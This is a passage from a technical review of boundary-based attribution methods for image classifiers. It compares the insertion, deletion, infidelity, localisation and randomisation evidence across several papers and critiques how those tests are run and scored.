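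Training can make a model less fragile. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) lists earlier remedies, which include smoothing the activation functions, penalising curvature directly and adversarial training. It adds that a model's gradient attributions are more robust when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The paper studies attributions based on gradients and attention, so its results don't show whether an attack would find a more stable endpoint in such a model.

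Robust training doesn't make the boundary search reliable. The search failed about as often on the most robust ImageNet model as on the standard one, and the baseline still depended on whether the analyst used PGD alone or added the Carlini-Wagner attack.

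## What the tests of faithfulness show

The papers on boundary-based methods use three kinds of evidence to argue that one heatmap is better than another. Insertion, deletion and infidelity scores measure whether the model's output responds to the pixels that the heatmap ranks highly. Comparison with bounding boxes shows how well the heatmap agrees with a person's label for where the object is, and expert review shows how well it agrees with a specialist's judgement.

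A faithful heatmap can score poorly against bounding boxes and in expert review. If a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them, the heatmap should highlight water, most of which lies outside the box around the boat. Only tests of whether the heatmap agrees with the model bear directly on faithfulness, and their scores depend heavily on how researchers run them.

### Insertion scores

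Four papers report insertion scores for Inception-v3 on ImageNet pictures. Higher is better.

| Method | Pan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues (MFABA) | Zhu and colleagues (AttEXplore) | Yavari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.199 |
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.279 | 0.397 | |
| BIG | | 0.484 | 0.356 | |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.463 | 0.424 | 0.384 |
| MFABA, sharp | | 0.541 | | |
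| AttEXplore | | | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| FAMPE, fixed $\alpha$ | | | | 0.531 |

Every boundary-based method beats IG in every column. But Pan and colleagues used a black baseline for IG, and the other three papers don't specify one, so a better baseline might have narrowed the gap.

The saliency map is a more informative comparison because it uses a single gradient at the input and doesn't involve finding a boundary. In tests by Pan and colleagues on 1,000 images, it scored only 0.024 below AGI with 20 classes, which needs up to 800 gradients. It slightly beat AGI with 10 classes, which scored 0.532. On ResNet152, AGI with 20 classes had a clearer advantage, scoring 0.503 to the saliency map's 0.407.

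The two papers by Zhu and colleagues report conflicting results on whether BIG improves on a saliency map. In the AttEXplore paper, the saliency map scored higher than BIG on all three convolutional networks. In the MFABA paper, BIG scored higher on the same three networks, usually with about twice the saliency map's score. On ResNet-50, the saliency map scored 0.256 and BIG 0.227 in the AttEXplore paper, compared with 0.144 and 0.291 in the MFABA paper. Much the same group wrote both papers, so rivalry between laboratories can't explain the conflict.

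One possible cause is the sign of the gradient. A pixel with a gradient of −0.4 affects the score as strongly as one with 0.4, but a ranking by signed values puts it near the bottom. The saliency map in the AttEXplore paper probably used absolute values, since it scored almost the same as the variant of AttEXplore without an attack. If the MFABA experiments ranked pixels by signed gradients, they put the saliency map at a disadvantage. But this wouldn't explain why BIG's score was also higher in those experiments.

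The ranking changes again on transformers. On ViT-B/16, Zhu and colleagues found that BIG had a higher insertion score than the saliency map (0.422 versus 0.373). SmoothGrad, which only averages gradients around the input, scored 0.428, slightly higher than both BIG and AGI. It also had the best deletion score of the ten methods. AttEXplore had the best insertion score, at 0.470.

Yavari and colleagues tested five networks with 1,000 images each. On average, FAMPE with a fixed $\alpha$ scored 0.425, AttEXplore 0.403, AGI 0.334 and IG 0.222. On the transformer MaxViT-T, however, AGI scored lower than IG (0.293 against 0.334) and had the worst insertion and deletion scores of all the methods. On the other transformer, ViT-B/16, AGI scored 0.435 and IG 0.255.

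More than half of FAMPE's average gain over AttEXplore comes from MaxViT-T. The gains on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 were between 4% and 6%, and the two methods tied on Inception-v3. For each network, Yavari and colleagues chose the $\alpha$ that gave the best average on the same images they then used for the comparison. This probably inflated the result only slightly, since the neighbouring values of $\alpha$ also beat AttEXplore on the four networks where FAMPE led.

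### Deletion scores

Deletion often gives the opposite result. In the MFABA experiments, IG had the best deletion score on all three networks, tied with the saliency map on one. Both versions of MFABA had the worst scores. AttEXplore also did worse than IG in its own paper, on all three convolutional networks and on ViT-B/16.

When Pan and colleagues increased the number of classes AGI used on ResNet152 from 1 to 20, its insertion score improved from 0.405 to 0.503, but its deletion score worsened from 0.044 to 0.060. IG's deletion score was better than both, at 0.030.

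Yavari and colleagues found the reverse. Their average deletion scores were 0.185 for IG, 0.156 for AGI, 0.141 for AttEXplore and 0.129 for FAMPE, so the boundary-based methods did better on both tests.

The papers on AGI, AttEXplore and FAMPE all treat deletion as less reliable than insertion. Their reason is that an image with some pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's confidence may collapse even if the removed pixels were unimportant. Removing a few scattered pixels can work much like an adversarial attack.

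This is a fair objection to deletion, but it also applies to insertion. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and shows the network unnatural images until most of the pixels are in place. It is hard to justify counting only insertion, particularly when it is the test on which the newer methods do well.

The insertion test probably favors concentrated heatmaps and the deletion test speckled ones, even if both kinds identify equally important pixels. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture of a dog, the 5% of pixels that a heatmap ranks highest could form one solid patch of about 50 by 50 pixels. Inserting that patch might show the network the dog's ear, while deleting it leaves the rest of the dog intact. If the same number of pixels are scattered across the picture, inserting them shows faint dots on a blank background, while deleting them leaves holes all over the dog.

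The results in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) fit this account. For ResNet50 on 3,000 ImageNet images, IG had the best deletion score of the established methods, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154. Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are smooth blobs, scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion.

The same paper measured how closely the network's late activations for partly filled-in images resembled those for the full image. The cosine similarity was 0.49 for images built from IG's ranking and 0.71 for those built from the ranking of Grad-CAM++, a close relative of Grad-CAM. IG's insertion score may therefore be low partly because the network responds strangely to scattered pixels. IG may also have picked worse pixels, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Blurring every heatmap by the same amount before ranking the pixels would show how much of the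 boundary-based methods' lead comes from smoothness.

### Why scores don't carry over between papers

Scores for the same method and network differ widely between papers. IG's deletion score on Inception-v3 is 0.028 in the AttEXplore paper and 0.165 in the FAMPE paper. Yavari and colleagues point out that the scores depend on the sample of images, the number of points on each curve, the image used to replace missing pixels, and the preprocessing. None of these is standardised, so a score for AGI from one paper can't be compared with a score for AttEXplore from another.

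Pan and colleagues started the insertion test from a blank image instead of the blurred copy used in the original test. A blurred copy already contains the colours and rough shapes, so the model may reach high confidence early even with a poor pixel ranking.

An outside comparison of AGI and IG, in *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024), used the blurred version and found hardly any difference between the two. It also tested them against the paper's own method, which adds noise and a second baseline term to IG. The table gives the scores as percentages.

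| Network | Insertion, IG | Insertion, AGI | Deletion, IG | Deletion, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 19.7 | 21.4 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| ResNet101 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 18.3 |
| ResNet152 | 31.6 | 31.7 | 23.4 | 14.2 |

On ResNet152, Pan and colleagues had found AGI almost twice as good as IG on insertion. Kumari and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was best, and it had the best insertion and deletion scores on all three networks, but they had no obvious reason to favour IG over AGI. The blurred start and the AGI settings, which Kumari and colleagues took from AGI's public code, may each explain some of the disagreement.

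Small differences within a paper also need caution. The AttEXplore paper gives two insertion scores, 0.420 and 0.425, for ResNet-50 with what appear to be identical settings. That gap is about a fifth of AGI's lead over the saliency map on Inception-v3. Of the papers that introduced boundary-based methods, only the FAMPE paper tests whether differences in insertion scores could be due to the choice of images. It resamples the images 10,000 times and counts a difference as significant if the 95% interval excludes zero.

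### Infidelity and accuracy curves

Some papers add other measures of agreement with the model. The formula for infidelity, where lower is better, is the following for a heatmap $A$ and a perturbation $I$:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top A - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Zhu and colleagues say AttEXplore is the most faithful method as measured by infidelity. It had the lowest infidelity on Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, but on VGG-16 it scored 0.600, higher than BIG (0.498) and the saliency map (0.499).

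Infidelity also depends on the overall size of the scores, which doesn't affect which pixels a heatmap highlights. Suppose $f(x) = 3x$ and a perturbation lowers $x$ by 1, so the output drops by 3. A score of 3 predicts the drop exactly. Doubling that score to 6 gives an error of 3 and an infidelity of 9, the same as a blank heatmap's score of 0.

This may explain the pattern in the results. On Inception-v3, IG's infidelity was 66.5, while AGI, BIG, the saliency map and AttEXplore all scored between 3.7 and 4.1. Four different methods would score that similarly if their values were so small that they predicted almost no change. The paper doesn't report the infidelity of a blank heatmap, which would settle the question, or say whether the heatmaps were rescaled first.

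The MFABA paper uses the accuracy information curve. The test starts from a blurred picture, sharpens the highest-scoring areas first and tracks how quickly the model becomes accurate. MFABA had the largest area under this curve on all three networks, but the differences between methods were small. On Inception-v3, the areas ranged from 0.515 for the saliency map to 0.539 for MFABA's smooth version. IG scored higher than BIG and AGI on ResNet-50 and VGG16, although it had scored far lower than them on insertion.

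### Boxes around the object

Wang and colleagues chose bounding boxes over these measures because they wanted to know whether a network associates the right features with a label. The box covered less than 80% of each of their 1,500 images. The table gives average scores for a standard ResNet50, where higher is better.

| Measure | BIG | AGI | IG | SmoothGrad | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
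| Overlap of positive pixels with the box | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Share of positive attribution inside the box | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Positive share of the attribution inside the box | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Concentration around a centre | 4.35 | 4.01 | 3.97 | 4.06 | 3.92 |

BIG's most striking result, a positive share of 0.87, is weak evidence of where its scores lie. As explained earlier, the search for a boundary tends to make BIG's scores positive. A heatmap that gave every pixel the same positive score would get a perfect 1.00 on this measure.

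The overlap measure has a similar flaw. It divides the number of positive pixels inside the box by the number of pixels that are positive, inside the box, or both. If the box covers a fraction $b$ of the picture and a heatmap makes a random fraction $p$ of the pixels positive, the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{bp}{b + p(1-b)}$$

If the box covers half the picture and half the pixels are positive, this overlap is 0.33, the same score as the saliency map and AGI. If 60% of the pixels are positive, it is 0.375, almost the same as BIG's 0.38. A uniform positive heatmap would score 0.50, higher than any method in the table. The results for the robust ResNet50 fit this explanation. AGI's positive share there was 0.88 instead of 0.58, and its overlap rose from 0.33 to 0.39, level with BIG's.

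The share of positive attribution inside the box is more informative, because making every pixel positive doesn't raise it above $b$. On this measure, SmoothGrad, which needs no boundary search, did as well as BIG on the standard model. BIG did clearly better only on the robust model.

Wang and colleagues don't report what a random heatmap would score, but Yavari and colleagues do, and the boxes in their sample covered 49% of the picture on average. If the boxes in the BIG experiments were about as large, then IG, AGI and the saliency map did no better than chance, with 47% to 50% of their positive attribution inside the box, and BIG did only modestly better, with 54%.

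Wang and colleagues also found many boxes that missed relevant objects or were too large to isolate the relevant features.

### Choosing settings by the test score

Localisation can still serve as an independent check on a method tuned for insertion. Yavari and colleagues used it this way for FAMPE. They measured how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a bounding box (the pointing game) and what share of the total absolute attribution lies inside the boxes.

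On average, FAMPE did slightly better than AttEXplore. With a fixed $\alpha$, it hit the box 76.4% of the time, compared with 75.4% for AttEXplore, and 69.0% of its attribution fell inside the box, compared with 68.2%. Most of this improvement came from MaxViT-T. Across five networks and two measures, FAMPE was significantly better in three of the ten comparisons and significantly worse in two.

Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each image raised insertion scores more consistently than it improved localisation. FAMPE chooses it with a shortened insertion test, and the full insertion score rose on every network, by 0.023 to 0.048. Localisation improved significantly in only three of ten comparisons with the fixed $\alpha$, and it got worse in one. On Inception-v3, the insertion score rose from 0.531 to 0.554, but the share of attribution inside the boxes fell from 76.5% to 75.7%. AttEXplore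 did better than this version of FAMPE on both localisation measures for that network.

These results support Yavari and colleagues' advice to check tuned settings against an independent measure. The researchers rightly add that the mismatch doesn't make insertion wrong, because a faithful heatmap can highlight context outside the box.

### High scores through different internal features

Zhang and McMillan show how far an insertion score can rise without the explanation improving. Their method searches directly for the pixels that maximise the insertion curve. For each of five levels of removal, from 10% to 90% of the image, it adjusts a soft mask for 100 rounds to raise the score of the predicted class. The masks are nested, so any pixel kept at a high level of removal is also kept at the lower ones. The heatmap is the average of the masks.

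This method scored 0.849 on ResNet50 and 0.729 on VGG16, compared with 0.566 and 0.487 for the best established methods. But its heatmaps were fragmented and noisy, and the same kind of optimisation could lead ResNet50 to assign an all-black picture to a requested class in 97% of cases, and VGG16 in 95%.

To find out whether the partial images relied on the same internal features as the original picture, Zhang and McMillan proceeded as follows:

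1. Take the original image and the last block of feature channels before the classifier.
2. Set to zero the channel whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class most.
3. Repeat until that probability is less than half its original value.
4. Run the insertion test again with all these channels still set to zero, and divide the new insertion score by the old one.

A low ratio means that the partial images depended on the channels that supported the original prediction. The established methods in the main comparison kept between 36% and 46% of their insertion scores. The directly optimised heatmaps kept 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, so most of their success came through other channels. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels had almost no effect on any method's score, so the scores did not fall merely because channels were removed.

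Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Their remedy blocks any update to the mask that would push an internal activation further from its value for the original image. With the strictest version, the ratios fell to 36% and 42%. The insertion scores also fell, to 0.512 and 0.590, but were still higher than those of the established methods.

The ratio also has weaknesses, because setting channels to zero can put the network into an unnatural state and no threshold separates a faithful heatmap from an unfaithful one. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, a similar test that masked patches of the image did not single out the directly optimised heatmaps, which kept 45% of their score, compared with 47% for AttnLRP, an established method.

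The experiments don't include BIG, AGI, MFABA, AttEXplore or FAMPE. None of these optimises the insertion curve as aggressively, and even FAMPE only chooses among eleven values of $\alpha$ for each image, so there is no particular reason to expect rerouting on the same scale. But much of the case for their faithfulness rests on insertion scores, and Zhang and McMillan's test would show whether those scores depend on the features behind the original prediction.

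### Randomising the model and the labels

Another way to test a heatmap is to change the model and see whether the heatmap changes too. If a method gives the same heatmap for a trained network and for one with random weights, it is probably just tracing edges in the photograph.

Pan and colleagues ran two such checks on AGI, one replacing the model's learned parameters with random ones and the other randomising the label. AGI's heatmap changed clearly both times. Guided backpropagation, an older method that passes only non-negative gradients back through the network, gave nearly the same heatmap after the label changed.

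This rules out the worst kind of failure, but the evidence is one example judged by eye. The test is also easy to pass. AGI builds its heatmap entirely from the model's gradients, so new weights would almost certainly change it. Even a heatmap of random noise would pass if it differed for each model. A stronger test would randomise the network one layer at a time over many images and report the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps. The papers on MFABA, AttEXplore and FAMPE don't include a randomisation check.

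### Eye scans, planted triggers and text

Almost all of this evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects. *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification* (2026) instead applies DeepLIFT, AGI and AttEXplore to eye scans, using a classifier based on VGG16. The two tasks are classifying diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina's blood vessels, from images of those vessels, and detecting fluid in cross-sections of the retina. The study scores the heatmaps by insertion and deletion and also assesses them visually.

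Yavari and colleagues cite the study for the observation that insertion rankings can disagree with experts' visual assessment. Yavari's group appears to have carried out the study, so it is probably not independent of the work on FAMPE, although it predates the comparison between FAMPE and AttEXplore.

When experts and insertion scores disagree about a heatmap, the fault may lie in the heatmap or in the classifier. Experts judge whether the heatmap marks the disease. If the classifier relies on a scanner artefact, a faithful heatmap will mark the artefact, and an expert will reject the heatmap because of a fault in the classifier. To tell which is at fault, researchers could edit the disputed area of the scan and check whether the prediction changes, as Wang and colleagues did when they removed each dog from a photograph.

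Planting a known cause of error avoids much of this ambiguity, because researchers can check whether a heatmap highlights it. Kumari and colleagues trained ResNets on pictures containing a small patch, or trigger, that makes the model give a wrong label. The patches covered 0.45% or 0.9% of the picture, and some were decoys that had no effect unless they appeared in a particular combination.

Kumari and colleagues say that IG and AGI still highlight a trigger after it moves to a position where it no longer changes the label. They count this as a mistake, but it may not be one if the moved trigger still lowers the model's confidence, because a faithful heatmap should then highlight it. Measuring the confidence with and without the moved trigger would show whether the heatmap was wrong.

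The papers that introduced BIG, AGI, MFABA, AttEXplore and FAMPE contain no tests on language models. Kumari and colleagues came closest to a test on text by including a model that answers written questions about pictures. They compared the explanations only by eye, and the model processes the question with an LSTM, an older type of network than the transformers behind current language models. Text also poses a problem that pictures don't, because words are discrete. A gradient attack has to change the vectors that represent the words, and it will usually end at vectors that match no word, so a user couldn't read the adversarial example to see what had changed.
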